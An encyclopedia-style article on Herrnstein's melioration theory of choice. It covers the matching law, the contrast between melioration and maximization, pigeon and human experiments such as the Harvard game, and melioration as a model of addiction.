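# Melioration: Herrnstein's theory of choice by local reward rates

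## The matching law and the melioration rule

Melioration is a theory of how people and animals choose repeatedly among the same options. The psychologists Richard Herrnstein and William Vaughan set it out in 1980, and Herrnstein later developed it with Drazen Prelec. According to the theory, a chooser shifts time toward whichever option currently yields more reward per unit of time or effort, without considering how that shift changes the options' later rewards. The usual theory in economics is maximization, in which people divide their behaviour to get the highest total reward from all options together. The two theories predict the same behaviour in many settings, but where they differ, a meliorating chooser gets less total reward than was possible. Herrnstein and Prelec (1991), in *Melioration*, argued that this can happen reliably in choices spread over time, such as how often to exercise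 or how much to save.

### Matching on two keys

The theory grew out of laboratory work on reinforcement, the psychologist's term for a reward that makes the behaviour it follows more likely. An experimenter delivers rewards on a schedule, a rule that links an animal's behaviour to its rewards. A variable-ratio schedule delivers a reward after an irregular number of responses, so that each response has the same chance of reward, as on a slot machine. A variable-interval schedule makes a reward available after an irregular time has passed, and the animal's next response collects it. Extra effort brings little additional reward on a variable-interval schedule. Gallistel points out in *Deconstructing the Law of Effect* that an animal that checks such an option more often than rewards come due will collect about the same amount however long it stays.

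In *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response* (1961), Herrnstein reported how three hungry pigeons divided their pecks between two keys. Each key ran its own variable-interval schedule, and a rewarded peck gave the bird four seconds of access to grain. Herrnstein varied how the rewards were split between the keys but kept the total at one every 1.5 minutes on average. The average intervals between rewards on the two keys were 3 and 3 minutes, 2.25 and 4.5 minutes, or 1.8 and 9 minutes, and in a fourth condition one key gave all the rewards. Once the birds' behavior had settled, the share of pecks on a key equalled the share of rewards from that key to within about 8%.

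The result depended on a 1.5-second delay after each switch between keys, during which no peck could earn food. Without this delay, the birds switched far more often, and two birds that got about 66% of their rewards from one key gave it only 50% and 56% of their pecks.

With B for responses, R for rewards obtained, and subscripts for the two options, the matching law is

R1/(R1 + R2) = B1/(B1 + B2)

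Researchers have since found matching in pigeons, mice, rats, monkeys and humans, according to *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* (2021), though most studies find that animals favour the better option somewhat less than the law predicts, a pattern called undermatching. To allow for undermatching, experimenters fit a looser equation, log(B1/B2) = a·log(R1/R2) + log b, in which a measures sensitivity to reward and b measures any bias toward one side. Under strict matching, both equal 1. According to the summary in *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* (2026), a is about 0.8 in animals, and the equation accounts for 90% or more of the variance.

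A little algebra turns the law into a statement about rates. Animals match with their time as well as with their pecks, so T, the time spent on an option, can stand in for B, and the law becomes

R1/T1 = R2/T2

Each side is a local reinforcement rate, the rewards obtained from an option divided by the time spent on it. The keys that delivered a reward every 2.25 and every 4.5 minutes yield about 27 and 13 rewards an hour. A bird that matches spends 40 minutes of the hour on the richer key and 20 on the poorer one, so its local rate on each key is 40 rewards an hour.

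To explain how a pigeon arrives at the matching point, Herrnstein suggested in 1961 that the bird pecks each key at a rate proportional to the food that key delivers, without comparing the keys. Matching then follows by arithmetic, because the constant of proportionality cancels when each key's share of the pecks is calculated. But Herrnstein pointed out that earlier experiments with a single key had not shown this proportionality. Animals responded too much when rewards were rare, or too little when they were frequent.

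### The answer of 1980

Herrnstein and Vaughan proposed that the animal does compare, and that what it compares is local rates. Zschache (2016), in *Melioration Learning in Two-Person Games*, quotes their formula: "behavior shifts toward higher local rates of reinforcement". Vaughan and Herrnstein later wrote the idea as a differential equation. Let p be the share of behaviour on option 1, and v1 and v2 the local rates of the two options. Then

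dp/dt = f(v1 − v2)

where f is an increasing function with f(0) = 0. If option 1 currently pays better, its share grows. If it pays worse, its share shrinks.

The movement stops when v1 = v2. It also stops when one option has taken all the behaviour and the other still pays no better, since p cannot go above 1 or below 0. Both outcomes satisfy the matching law. Equal local rates are just the law rewritten, and an animal that gives option 1 all its responses also gets all its rewards there. (Exclusive choice of the worse option would satisfy the law too, for the same trivial reason. Melioration is the more specific theory, because it fixes the direction in which behaviour moves.)

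The schedules determine which outcome an animal reaches. Equal local reward rates can hold steady only if an option's rate falls relative to the other's as the animal uses it more. This happens with two variable-interval schedules, because the longer a bird neglects a key, the more likely a reward is waiting there. With two variable-ratio schedules, the richer one stays richer however much the bird pecks it, so a meliorating bird ends up pecking only that key.

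### Why equal rates can miss the maximum

Suppose the local rates depend on how the chooser has been dividing behaviour, so that v1 and v2 are functions of p. The total reward per unit of behaviour is

V(p) = p·v1(p) + (1 − p)·v2(p)

and its slope is

V′(p) = [v1 − v2] + [p·v1′ + (1 − p)·v2′]

The first bracket is what the chooser gains by moving a little behaviour from option 2 to option 1 at the current rates. The second is the effect of that move on the rates, added up over all the chooser's behaviour. For a maximizer, the two brackets must sum to zero at any maximum short of exclusive choice, whereas a meliorator stops when the first bracket alone is zero.

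Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993), in *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, called the neglected effect an internality, by analogy with an externality, because it falls on the chooser's later self rather than on other people. In their example, a diner gets free hamburger and caviar. Hamburger tastes the same however often the diner eats it, but caviar becomes less enjoyable with repetition. A meliorator eats caviar until it is no more enjoyable than hamburger, so having caviar available adds nothing to the diner's pleasure. A maximizer rations caviar, and so at every meal passes up some that would have tasted better than the hamburger.

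Few people are likely to sit at either extreme all the time. Some avoid drugs for fear of addiction, and some fast during the day to enjoy dinner more. To cover such cases Herrnstein and colleagues put a weight μ on the internality. Their own model is a consumer's problem over two periods, but the weight carries over directly to the brackets above:

[v1 − v2] + μ·[p·v1′ + (1 − p)·v2′] = 0

Melioration is μ = 0 and maximization is μ = 1, so researchers can measure what raises or lowers μ instead of debating which theory is true.

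The clearest worked example is a tennis riddle in Herrnstein's *Rational Choice Theory* (1990). A player whose opponent has come to the net can either lob or hit a passing shot. Both shots work better as a surprise, especially lobs. A lob wins the point with probability 0.9 when the opponent does not expect it and 0.1 when the opponent fully expects it. A passing shot wins with probability 0.4 when unexpected and 0.3 when fully expected. The opponent's expectations follow the player's recent habits, so if p is the share of lobs, a lob wins with probability 0.9 − 0.8p and a passing shot with probability 0.3 + 0.1p.

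Setting these equal gives p = 2/3, where the player wins 0.367 of points with either shot. The overall fraction of points won is V = 0.3 + 0.7p − 0.9p², which peaks at 0.436 when p = 0.39. Under melioration, the player therefore wins about a sixth fewer points than the maximum possible.

| Share of lobs | Lob wins | Passing shot wins | Points won overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.300 |
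| 0.39 (maximization, μ = 1) | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.436 |
| 0.48 (μ = 0.5) | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.428 |
| 0.67 (melioration, μ = 0) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.367 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.100 |

At the best mix, a lob wins with probability 0.59 and a passing shot with probability 0.34, but the player still has to hit a passing shot most of the time. This makes the maximum hard to find by comparing the two shots. A player who gives the internality half its proper weight (the row for μ = 0.5) recovers eight ninths of the loss, because the curve is flat near its peak.

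Herrnstein put the tennis riddle to many people, including committed rational choice theorists. Nearly everyone who played along described a strategy of using the better shot until it stops being better, then switching. Nobody noticed without prompting that this might be a poor plan. These were conversations, not an experiment, and a real opponent is craftier than the one in the riddle. In theory, matching can do even worse than it does in the tennis case. Prelec (1982) constructed a choice between two options in which matching holds the overall reward rate at 3.00, the lowest of the three rules compared, while always picking the option with the higher immediate chance of reward yields 3.48.

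The two theories agree whenever the second bracket is zero. The simplest case is when payoffs do not depend on past choices, as with two variable-ratio schedules. Herrnstein and colleagues suspected that standard economic analysis had done well with experimental subjects largely because many experiments were of this kind or had internalities that subjects could handle.

Melioration and maximization also agree, though less obviously, in Herrnstein's 1961 experiment. On two variable-interval schedules, the bird collects roughly fixed numbers of rewards, R1 and R2, however it splits its time. Then v1 = R1/p and v2 = R2/(1 − p), and the second bracket equals v2 − v1, which exactly cancels the first, so the total is the same for every split. In practice, a bird that neglects a key for too long loses a few rewards, so the total has a shallow maximum at or near the matching point. The 1961 pigeons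 would therefore have pecked in much the same way whether they were meliorating or maximizing. To distinguish the two, later experimenters gave pigeons and people pairs of options whose internalities do not cancel.

### Does the rule describe a process?

Staddon (1992), in *Rationality, melioration and law-of-effect models for choice*, complained that melioration is poorly defined. The equation supports this complaint, since it allows f to be any increasing function. Zschache argues that the rule is vague and long-run behaviour can't be analysed until f is specified. This slightly overstates the problem, because the resting points are the same for every f, but the rule does leave open how quickly behaviour approaches them.

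A more serious gap is that the theory does not specify how much of the past to use when calculating the local rate, which is rewards divided by time. The last ten seconds and the last ten days can give quite different rates. Zschache averages every reward an option has ever produced. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* (2026) instead uses a "local matching law" in which a fitted learning rate determines how fast old rewards fade. In that model, an option's value also fades on trials when the mouse chooses the other one, so it tracks rewards per trial overall rather than rewards per choice of that option. This differs from the local rate Herrnstein and Vaughan had in mind.

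Gallistel also argues that no version of melioration has reproduced the details of matching behaviour, and that no one has found a defensible time window for estimating local reward rates. A short window makes the animal's estimates so noisy that it will often adjust in the wrong direction, while a long one makes it adjust slowly. With either window, the animal can only reach a new matching point by trying intermediate splits of its behaviour and seeing how much reward they produce.

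Gallistel and three collaborators looked for this slowness in rats. The animals held down two levers to earn rewarding brain stimulation on variable-interval schedules. The ratio of the two reward rates took one of five values between 9:1 and 1:9, and it changed to another value without a signal at some point in each two-hour session. The rats often moved from one stable split of their time to a very different one within five rounds of visits to the levers, and sometimes within a single round. Results from pigeons have also contradicted melioration. In *Choice in Transition* (1988), the birds acquired a preference between two variable-ratio schedules along a curve that fitted a rival account, the kinetic model.

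The rat result is strong evidence against gradual drift. A defender could reply that the rats met the same five pairs of schedules repeatedly and had learned where to go for each, but this adds a memory that the 1980 rule does not include. Gallistel prefers to treat matching as a fixed policy, in which the rat estimates the income from each lever (rewards per unit of total time) and sets the average lengths of its visits to the levers in the same ratio. The division of its time then changes as soon as the estimates do.

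An innate matching policy would replace melioration as the mechanism but keep most of the contrast with maximization. A rat with such a policy also ends up with equal local rates and neglects the internality. Gallistel thinks the policy is innate partly because pigeons and people follow it even when it gives them the lowest possible return.

Cleaveland (2024), in *The active time model of concurrent choice*, used simulations to address the missing window. The simulated bird remembered its last 15, 30 or 60 responses. At each step it used that memory to compute each key's local reward rate, then pecked the key with the higher rate, choosing at random if the rates were equal. One key always produced rewards three times as often as the other, so strict matching meant choosing it 75% of the time. When the bird could peck freely on schedules averaging 20 and 60 seconds, it chose the richer key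 62%, 63% and 69% of the time as the window grew. With intervals three times as long, it did so 55%, 58% and 61% of the time. A real animal with the usual sensitivity of 0.8 would choose the richer key about 71% of the time, so only the longest window on the shorter schedules gets close.

The simulated birds were worse at reproducing the order of individual pecks. Cleaveland used a score that is 1 if every peck goes to the key with the higher momentary chance of reward and 0.5 if the bird is indifferent to those chances. Real pigeons score between 0.7 and 0.9 when pecking freely and about 0.5 when the experimenter spaces out their choices. The meliorating birds scored between 0.17 and 0.31 because they stayed on one key for long runs while a reward became more and more likely on the other. As with real pigeons, though, their chance of switching did not depend on how long they had been on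 a key.

Some of this failure comes from how the simulation was designed. A memory of 60 pecks covers about a minute, in which the leaner pair of schedules delivers only one or two rewards, and always pecking the better key produces much more abrupt shifts than a gradual change in p. In the paper's own alternative, the active time model, the chance of switching depends on the time since the last peck. This model fitted all four sets of data in the comparison, but its switching probabilities were taken from the recorded behavior of pigeons, and Cleaveland cannot yet derive them from reinforcement.

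The fourth set of data is harder for melioration to explain. An experimenter trained pigeons on two separate pairs of keys, one with schedules of 20 and 40 seconds and the other with schedules of 40 and 80, and then offered them the two 40-second keys together. Local rates in the first pair are about twice as high, so melioration predicts a preference for the 40-second key from that pair. The birds preferred the 40-second key from the second pair by four to one, and later experiments of the same design also found a preference for it. Changing the length of the window would not explain this result, because it does not change which key had the higher local rate in training.

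## Experiments with pigeons and people

To tell melioration from maximization, an experimenter has to offer two options that respond differently to being used. Prelec (1982), in *Matching, Maximizing, and the Hyperbolic Reinforcement Feedback Function*, worked out how the difference matters. He described a schedule by two costs, the time d and the number of responses a that it takes to earn one reward. With b responses per minute, the reward rate is then

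r = b/(db + a)

A variable-ratio schedule has d = 0, since it demands only responses. A variable-interval schedule demands mostly time, plus a response or so to collect the reward. A matcher ends up with the same r/b on every schedule. A maximizer instead equalizes the gain from one more response, and for schedules of this form that gives

b1/b2 = √(a1/a2) · (r1/r2)

This is the matching law with a bias toward the schedule that requires more responses. When both schedules are variable-interval, as in Herrnstein's 1961 experiment, a1 = a2 and there is no bias. But suppose one key gives a reward once every 36 pecks on average, and the other is a variable-interval key that needs only one peck to collect an available reward. For a maximizing bird, the ratio of pecks on the first key to pecks on the second should then be six times the corresponding ratio of rewards.

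Prelec thought that even behavior on a single key was evidence against maximizing. In a 1968 experiment, one pigeon pecked 72 times a minute on a schedule that made food available every 5.4 minutes on average. By his formula, each extra peck at that rate adds about 1/150,000 of a reward. A maximizer that finds this worthwhile should peck just as fast on a schedule that gives one reward per 150,000 pecks, but no one expects a pigeon to do so. Kagel, Battalio and Green, in *Matching versus maximizing*, criticized this reasoning and presented data that they took to favor maximizing. Prelec (1983) replied that the alleged errors were unfounded and that the new data did not favor either theory. Experiments with two different kinds of schedule test maximizing more directly.

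### Pigeons that give up food

Gene Heyman and Herrnstein ran one such experiment in 1986. Each of two options delivered food at irregular intervals, and a pigeon could switch between them with a single peck. The timer for one option ran only while the bird was on it, while the timer for the other ran all the time, though the bird had to go there to collect the food. To get the most food, a bird should stay mostly on the option whose timer stops when it leaves, and visit the other now and then to collect any food that is due.

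Midway through, two of the birds started on a new pair of schedules. Maximization predicted that they would spend no time on the option with the running clock, while melioration predicted that they would spend almost all their time there. Because of the schedules they had just left, both birds initially spent a quarter of their time or less on that option, which put them close to the maximum. Over several weeks of daily sessions they drifted toward the matching point, and their earnings fell almost steadily. By the end they had lost more than a third of their food. Over the whole experiment, the pigeons earned less than they would have by choosing at random.

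The slow drift resembles the gradual change in p that Herrnstein and Vaughan's equation describes. It is quite unlike the abrupt shifts of Gallistel's rats, which had experienced their schedules many times before.

Herrnstein and colleagues counted about six experiments on rats and pigeons with roughly this design, in which the animals typically lost between a quarter and a third of the available rewards. Herrnstein also cites the pied wagtail, a small wild bird that the biologist Alasdair Houston and others studied around Oxford. It finds its food on something close to this pair of schedules, and it spends too much time on the source it needs to visit only occasionally.

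The main objection is that pigeons may value rest as well as food. On a ratio schedule only pecking earns food, whereas on an interval schedule a bird can rest while the clock runs. A bird that spends extra time on the interval key might therefore still be maximizing. Green, Rachlin and Hanson (1983), in *Matching and Maximizing with Concurrent Ratio‐Interval Schedules*, removed most of this advantage by running ratio schedules on both keys. Pecks on one key advanced only its own counter, while pecks on the other advanced both. The pigeons favored the key that advanced both counters, as maximizing predicts.

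Green and colleagues counted this as a success for maximization. Herrnstein and colleagues placed the same data between the two theories, because the birds sampled the other key more than a maximizer would but less than melioration requires. Both descriptions can be true, since the birds' bias can be in the direction maximization predicts but smaller than it predicts. The effort objection is weaker against the 1986 experiment, in which food depended on where a bird spent its time and not on how fast it pecked.

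### Vaughan's experiment and its critics

In *Melioration, Matching, and Maximization*, Vaughan (1981) set the local rates directly. How a pigeon divided its time between two keys in one period determined the reward rates on both keys in the next. In the first condition, melioration predicted that the birds would settle at between 0.125 and 0.25 of their time on one of the keys, a range that also gave the most food. In the second condition, Vaughan changed the local rates so that the same key had the higher reward rate when birds spent between 0.25 and 0.75 of their time on it. Melioration now predicted a move to between 0.75 and 0.875, where the birds would get less food. The birds moved toward the key with the higher local rate, and got less food as a result.

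A pigeon could produce this result without comparing local rates. In *molecular maximizing*, the animal pecks whichever key is more likely to produce food at that moment. Silberberg and Ziriax (1985), in *Molecular Maximizing Characterizes Choice on Vaughan's (1981) Procedure*, repeated the procedure in eight phases. In four phases, each period lasted four minutes, as in one of Vaughan's conditions, and the birds behaved much as Vaughan's had. In the other four, each period lasted six seconds, and the birds' choices no longer fitted melioration, matching or maximization of the overall rate. Simulated birds that followed the molecular rule gave similar results to the real birds at both period lengths.

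A meliorator might fail to keep up when the local rates change every six seconds. But the theory specifies no time window, so a result that should count against melioration can always be attributed to rates that changed too fast.

Vaughan had not shown that the preference would reverse when the conditions were reversed, or that local rates controlled choice within a session. Bland, Cowie and colleagues (2018), in *Melioration revisited*, tested both by running pigeons through the conditions repeatedly. For most of the birds, behavior followed the local rates each time those rates changed. The within-session data suggested that pigeons spend more time on the locally richer key, even when they get less food by doing so, if they can tell the local rates apart. Vaughan's finding is therefore sound, but it does not rule out molecular maximizing, since Silberberg and Ziriax's simulated birds produced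 the same result.

These experiments are evidence against maximization of the overall rate, but a different kind of test poses a problem for melioration. Williams and Royalty (1989), in *A test of the melioration theory of matching*, trained animals on two separate pairs of options, then offered them one option from each pair. One had a high absolute rate of reward (rewards per unit of total time) but a low local rate, and the other had the reverse. Under matching, a key that gives 40 rewards an hour beside one that gives 10 has a local rate of 50 an hour, while a key that gives 20 beside one that gives 60 has a local rate of 80. The animals preferred the option with the higher absolute rate, whereas melioration predicts a preference for the higher local rate.

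This agrees with the earlier finding that pigeons preferred the 40-second key from the poorer of two pairs. A defender of melioration could say that the theory covers only how an animal shifts between options it is using together, not how it chooses between options it has never encountered together. That would preserve the theory's account of Vaughan's experiment, but it would give up the idea that the local rate is what an animal learns about an option.

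### The two-key delay task

Herrnstein, Prelec and Vaughan studied this conflict in human volunteers in 1986. Each of 17 people sat at two keys and earned two cents for every press made while a light was on. After each press, the light went off for a few seconds. The volunteers had 100 practice presses and then ten minutes to earn as much as they could, so they could earn more only by shortening the delays. The experimenters told them that it was in their interest to complete as many trials as possible, but did not tell them what controlled the delays.

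Key 1 always gave a delay two seconds shorter than key 2. But both delays grew with the share of key 1 in the last ten presses. If x is that share, the delays in seconds are

after key 1: 2 + 4x
after key 2: 4 + 4x

and the average delay is 4 + 2x. Someone who always presses key 2 waits 4 seconds each time, and someone who always presses key 1 waits 6. Each press of key 1 saves two seconds at once. It also adds 0.4 seconds to each of ten delays, beginning with its own, or four seconds in all. A maximizer therefore presses key 2 every time, except at the very end of the session. A meliorator presses key 1 every time and earns two thirds as much.

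None of the 17 subjects maximized. All but one pressed key 1 more often than key 2, and over 40% chose key 1 at least nine times in ten. Some continued for several sessions without any systematic change. The experimenters tried the task themselves, and Herrnstein reports that a two-second difference is hard to ignore. People sometimes sensed that their choices were affecting the delays but did not know how to interpret this.

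Researchers now call tasks of this design the Harvard game. *Melioration as rational choice* (Sims, Neth and colleagues, 2013) traces the name to a 1997 work by Rachlin and Laibson. One option always gives a larger immediate reward, but choosing it lowers the later rewards from both options.

Economists told Herrnstein that the task was too complicated to reveal people's tendency to maximize. He answered that few everyday decisions are simpler, and that a tendency that breaks down in this task must be fragile. His answer is fair, but it doesn't identify which complication keeps people from maximizing.

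### The money machine

In their 1993 paper, Herrnstein and colleagues studied that question with a computerized "money machine". Volunteers at Harvard and the University of Chicago pressed an arrow key to drop a coin from one of two hoppers, and typically earned about $10 a session. In most of the experiments, consistent maximizing paid about 50% more than consistent melioration.

To compare conditions, the paper scored each person on two indices. Suppose maximization calls for choosing the right hopper a share MAX of the time, melioration calls for MEL, and the person actually chooses it a share C of the time. Then

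maximization index = 1 − |MAX − C| / |MAX − MEL|
melioration index = 1 − |MEL − C| / |MAX − MEL|

A score of 1 means the person was exactly at the predicted point. The scores need careful interpretation because someone who presses at random gets a middling score on both. If melioration predicts always choosing one hopper and maximization predicts always choosing the other, random pressing scores 0.5 on each.

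The first experiment varied the averaging window, the number of recent choices that determined how much each option paid. Its 64 volunteers did a task that roughly modeled overwork. The more often they chose the "work" hopper, the less both hoppers paid, and the work hopper's pay fell faster. The maximization index was 0.81 with a window of 6 choices and 0.67 with a window of 20. Random pressing would have scored about 0.45, so people did fairly well with both windows, and they improved during the session. Half of them saw an unexplained arrow on the screen that showed their recent share of choices. The arrow made no significant difference over the final half of the session.

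A smaller experiment with 16 people used options that each lost value with use, like the caviar in the earlier example. Window size made a difference only in the first of two sessions, when the melioration index was 0.73 with a window of 20 and 0.47 with a window of 6. In the second session, the index was about 0.5 with either window.

People meliorated most with the payoffs of the 1986 task, in which one option was always better than the other by a fixed amount. The table gives the melioration index for the versions that used these payoffs.

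| Version of the task | Melioration index |
|---|---|
| Choices change the value of the coins | 0.31 |
| Choices change the speed of the coins | 0.78 |
| Speed, repeated with new volunteers | 0.85 |
| Speed, with a window of 3 instead of 10 | 0.46 |
| Speed, with every coin a loss | about 0.74 |
| Speed, no hint | 0.86 |
| Speed, medium hint | 0.73 |
| Speed, strong hint | 0.40 |

The difference between the results for value and speed is the largest in the series. A coin's value appears on the screen as a number, but people have to estimate a delay before they can work out how their choices affect it. In the first session, people moved toward maximizing when their choices changed the coins' value and toward melioration when their choices changed the speed, so they learned to meliorate. The difference did not appear with another pair of payoffs, in which one hopper's advantage shrank and then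 reversed as people used it more, and choices stayed near 50-50 for both value and speed. The point where two options pay equally is hard to find when they already pay almost the same.

Shortening the window to 3 choices moved people only to the middle of the scale. Trials took about five seconds, so the current delay depended only on choices made in the last 15 seconds, yet most people still failed to maximize.

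People might choose the faster coin out of impatience, even if they know they will earn less later as a result. To test this, Herrnstein and colleagues had 64 volunteers play once with coins that they earned and once with coins that they lost. When each coin costs a cent, the player wants coins to drop slowly. A meliorator then picks the slower coin on each trial, which speeds up both hoppers, whereas impatience for the quick coin would lead to the best long-run result. People came slightly closer to maximizing when they were losing coins, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). With a window of 10, they still mostly meliorated by picking the slow coin, which impatience cannot explain.

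The last experiment divided 36 volunteers into three groups of 12 and gave hints to two of the groups. The medium hint was that repeated choices might change the speed of one or both payoffs. The strong hint identified which option, if chosen repeatedly, would speed up both payoffs and which would slow both down. Even after the strong hint, only three of the 12 came close to maximizing, and two still meliorated. The group with the medium hint moved closer to melioration in the final third of the session. Several people in the hinted groups chose badly on more than a quarter of those last trials but described a sensible rule when the experimenters asked. Some who defied the instructions said they had not believed them, or that what they saw on the screen had persuaded them otherwise.

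### When people maximize

Herrnstein and colleagues concluded that melioration in this form is "clearly inadequate" as a general theory of human choice. They proposed cognitive and motivational causes for where a person falls between the two rules, which μ represents. The cognitive cause is lack of information or skill. A meliorator needs to know only each option's current reward, while a maximizer must also notice the internality, judge its size and work out what to do about it. The motivational cause is temptation, as when someone knows that a habit is harmful but gives the present more weight.

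Most of the results fit the cognitive account better. Longer windows and rewards that are harder to measure make the internality harder to detect, and both moved people toward melioration. The results with hints are harder to classify, because people who have heard the rule and still break it may be confused, tempted or unconvinced. The four researchers who wrote the 1993 paper disagreed about which account the hint experiment supported.

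Later work found a similar split with another kind of reward. *A re‐examination of melioration and rational choice* (Tunney and Shanks, 2002) reported four experiments in which people maximized when their choices changed the size of the payoffs but meliorated when their choices changed the probability of being paid. A person can see the size of a payoff in one trial but has to estimate a probability from many. Practice without rewards overcame the melioration. This is a little puzzling, because the 1993 volunteers also had unpaid practice and still meliorated when the reward was speed.

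Other researchers gave people more information, with mixed results. The rewards in a Harvard game depend on its current state, which is usually the player's recent mix of choices. Gureckis and Love (2009), in *Short-term gains, long-term pains*, found that people resisted the short-term reward better when visual cues readily matched this state. The arrow in the 1993 experiment also displayed the state but had very little effect, so a cue's effect probably depends on its form or on whether people understand what it represents.

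Telling people how much they stand to earn seems less useful. In *Melioration Dominates Maximization*, Neth, Sims and Gray used a version of Tunney and Shanks's task and gave players frequent feedback on the gains they could expect and the best gains possible, but the players continued to meliorate. Such feedback can show people that they are doing badly without showing them which choices lower their earnings.

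Otto and Love (2010), in *You don't want to know what you're missing*, found that players were much less able to maximize their long-term gains when they were shown, after each choice, what the other option would have paid at that moment. In a Harvard game, the short-term option always pays more at the moment of choice, so this information drew attention to that option's advantage without showing that choosing it reduced later payoffs.

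## Melioration as an explanation of addiction

Alcoholism builds up from many small decisions about whether to have a drink, few of which seem important at the time. Herrnstein and Prelec called this distributed choice, meaning a pattern, such as a diet or a work habit, that results from many small choices rather than from a single decision. They observed that people's complaints about their own choices seem to cluster around such patterns, like working too hard, exercising too little, overeating or overspending. Between 1989 and 1992 they developed a theory of addiction as a distributed choice that goes wrong.

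### A model of addiction

Herrnstein described the model as a choice between two options, taking the drug and doing anything else. As someone takes the drug more often, they develop tolerance and each use gives less pleasure. Heavy use also makes everything else less rewarding, by dulling other pleasures or damaging work and family life. Yet the drug remains the better option at each moment until use is very high, so a meliorator takes it more and more often.

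The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Let x be the share of choices that go to the drug. Each use of the drug is worth 10 − 8x, and each choice of something else is worth 6 − 3x. The average value per choice is then

V = x(10 − 8x) + (1 − x)(6 − 3x) = 6 + x − 5x²

| Share of choices given to the drug | Value of the drug | Value of other activities | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
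| 0 (abstinence) | 10.0 | 6.0 | 6.00 |
| 0.1 (maximization) | 9.2 | 5.7 | 6.05 |
| 0.4 | 6.8 | 4.8 | 5.60 |
| 0.8 (melioration) | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.60 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.00 |

Use climbs until x = 0.8, where both options are worth 3.6. The user then gets 40% less than someone who never uses the drug. Cutting back would raise the user's overall return, but it would also make the drug the better option again. At x = 0.7, for example, the drug is worth 4.4 and other activities 3.9.

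Most of the harm comes from the damage to other activities. If those activities were always worth 6, use would stop rising at x = 0.5, and the user would be no worse off than an abstainer. Herrnstein and colleagues described the same pattern in people who overwork. Long hours spoil a person's time with family and friends, which makes work more attractive by comparison, so the person works even more. Herrnstein also applied the model to stale romances that people stay in because their other relationships have lapsed. Heavy phone use would fit too, if it made both the phone and everything else less enjoyable.

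Gene Heyman, who ran the 1986 pigeon experiment with Herrnstein, later built a model of the same form. In one version (Heyman, 2013, *Addiction*), a person who compares the options one choice at a time takes the drug about 80% of the time, while one who compares whole patterns of use takes it about 18% of the time. In another version, the alternative to the drug becomes more rewarding with practice, and drug use does not reduce its reward. Both people then use the drug moderately. Whether use escalates may depend largely on what other activities are available to a person.

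In this model, a person can gain by losing an option. If the drug disappears, the average reward of the meliorator in the example rises from 3.6 to 6.0. A maximizer could never gain this way, because a maximizer can ignore an option that isn't worth taking. Herrnstein treated gaining from the loss of an option as the mark of an addiction. The model also gives a reason for treatments that demand total abstinence, because a meliorator can't sustain light use. Light use, at x = 0.1, is the best pattern, but there the drug is worth 9.2 and everything else 5.7, so the meliorator's use climbs again.

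Herrnstein argued that abstinence is easier to keep up because people who never use the drug never experience how rewarding it is at low levels of use. This explanation fits someone who has never tried the drug better than a former user who remembers how rewarding it was. In the example, the drug's advantage is largest at zero use, so the former user needs something besides melioration to stay abstinent.

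A tax also helps. A tax of 2 per use lowers the drug's value to 8 − 8x, and use settles at x = 0.4. The user then gets 4.8 per choice even after paying the tax, compared with 3.6 before. A bonus of 2 for choosing other activities would reduce use by the same amount. To bring a meliorator down to the best share of 0.1, the tax would have to be 3.5, which equals the internality at that point.

### Evidence from drug users

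In *Decision biases and persistent illicit drug use*, Heyman and Dunn (2002) tested drug users on a task much like the Harvard game. They compared 22 patients at a drug clinic, who had used opiates or stimulants for ten years on average, with 21 local residents who had rarely used such drugs. Every choice earned the same amount of money, but the delays differed. One option gave a shorter wait for the next trial, while the other gave a shorter average wait over the next two trials. The patients were more likely than the residents to favor the option with the shorter wait for the next trial.

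The game had five versions, which differed in how much time a player could save immediately by switching to the short-term option. Both groups made better long-term choices when this saving was small. The groups differed most when the saving was large.

The result fits the melioration account, but it does not show that melioration causes addiction. The patients had used drugs for years before the test, so drug use may have changed how they chose. Poverty or poor schooling could also have affected both their drug use and their choices. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to test people before they start using drugs and then follow them. The game's later effects also arrive within two trials, whereas a drug habit can take years to ruin a marriage.

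Later comparisons used different tasks. In *Decision-making in stimulant and opiate addicts in protracted abstinence*, people chose cards from decks that were either profitable or unprofitable in the long run. Their score was the number of good choices minus the number of bad choices in each set of 20. Compared with people with no drug history, former heroin users scored 2.8 points lower and former amphetamine users scored 1.1 points lower. However, choosing one deck doesn't lower what the others pay, so this task doesn't test whether people ignore an internality.

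Heyman's wider case for addiction as a disorder of choice rests on how people quit. *Addiction and Choice* (Heyman, 2013) used a US survey of more than 42,000 people, which asked those who had ever been dependent on a drug how long their dependence lasted. Half of those dependent on cocaine had recovered within 4 years, compared with 6 years for marijuana and 16 for alcohol. Only 16% of people who were dependent at the time of the survey were in treatment, even counting self-help groups. People who quit often cited money, fear of arrest or the respect of their families as reasons.

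Heyman also found that the chance of recovery stayed about the same from year to year. His fitted curves imply that roughly 16% of those still dependent on cocaine recover each year, compared with 5% for alcohol. He concluded that further exposure to a drug does not make quitting harder. This conclusion is less certain than the data, because people also get older and take on jobs and children, which could make quitting easier by about as much as continued drug use makes it harder.

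These findings are good evidence that many addicts can respond to ordinary reasons for stopping. They are weaker evidence for melioration, since a meliorator at x = 0.8 stays there unless something changes the value of the options. Heyman (1996) proposed in *Resolving the contradictions of addiction* that people can switch between a local frame, in which they compare single choices, and a global frame, in which they compare longer patterns. On this view, people control their use in the global frame and relapse when they return to the local one.

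Heyman argues that addiction looked incurable for decades because researchers studied mostly people in treatment, who tended to have the characteristics that predict not quitting. All the drug users in his experiment with Dunn were clinic patients, so his argument also limits what that experiment can show.

### Rival explanations

Three other theories explain why people keep taking a drug that harms them. Economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed in 1988 that addicts are rational. Psychiatrist George Ainslie attributes addiction to the way people discount delayed rewards. Many neuroscientists and clinicians regard addiction as a brain disease. The table compares the theories' predictions.

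| Theory | Why heavy use continues | Effect of a price rise announced for later | Can losing the option help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melioration | The drug is better at each moment | None until the price rises | Yes |
| Rational addiction | Its benefits exceed all its costs, including later addiction | Use falls immediately | No |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Immediate rewards temporarily outweigh larger later ones | Use falls immediately | Yes, and people may arrange it themselves |
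| Brain disease | Changes in the brain make use compulsive | Little or none | Yes |

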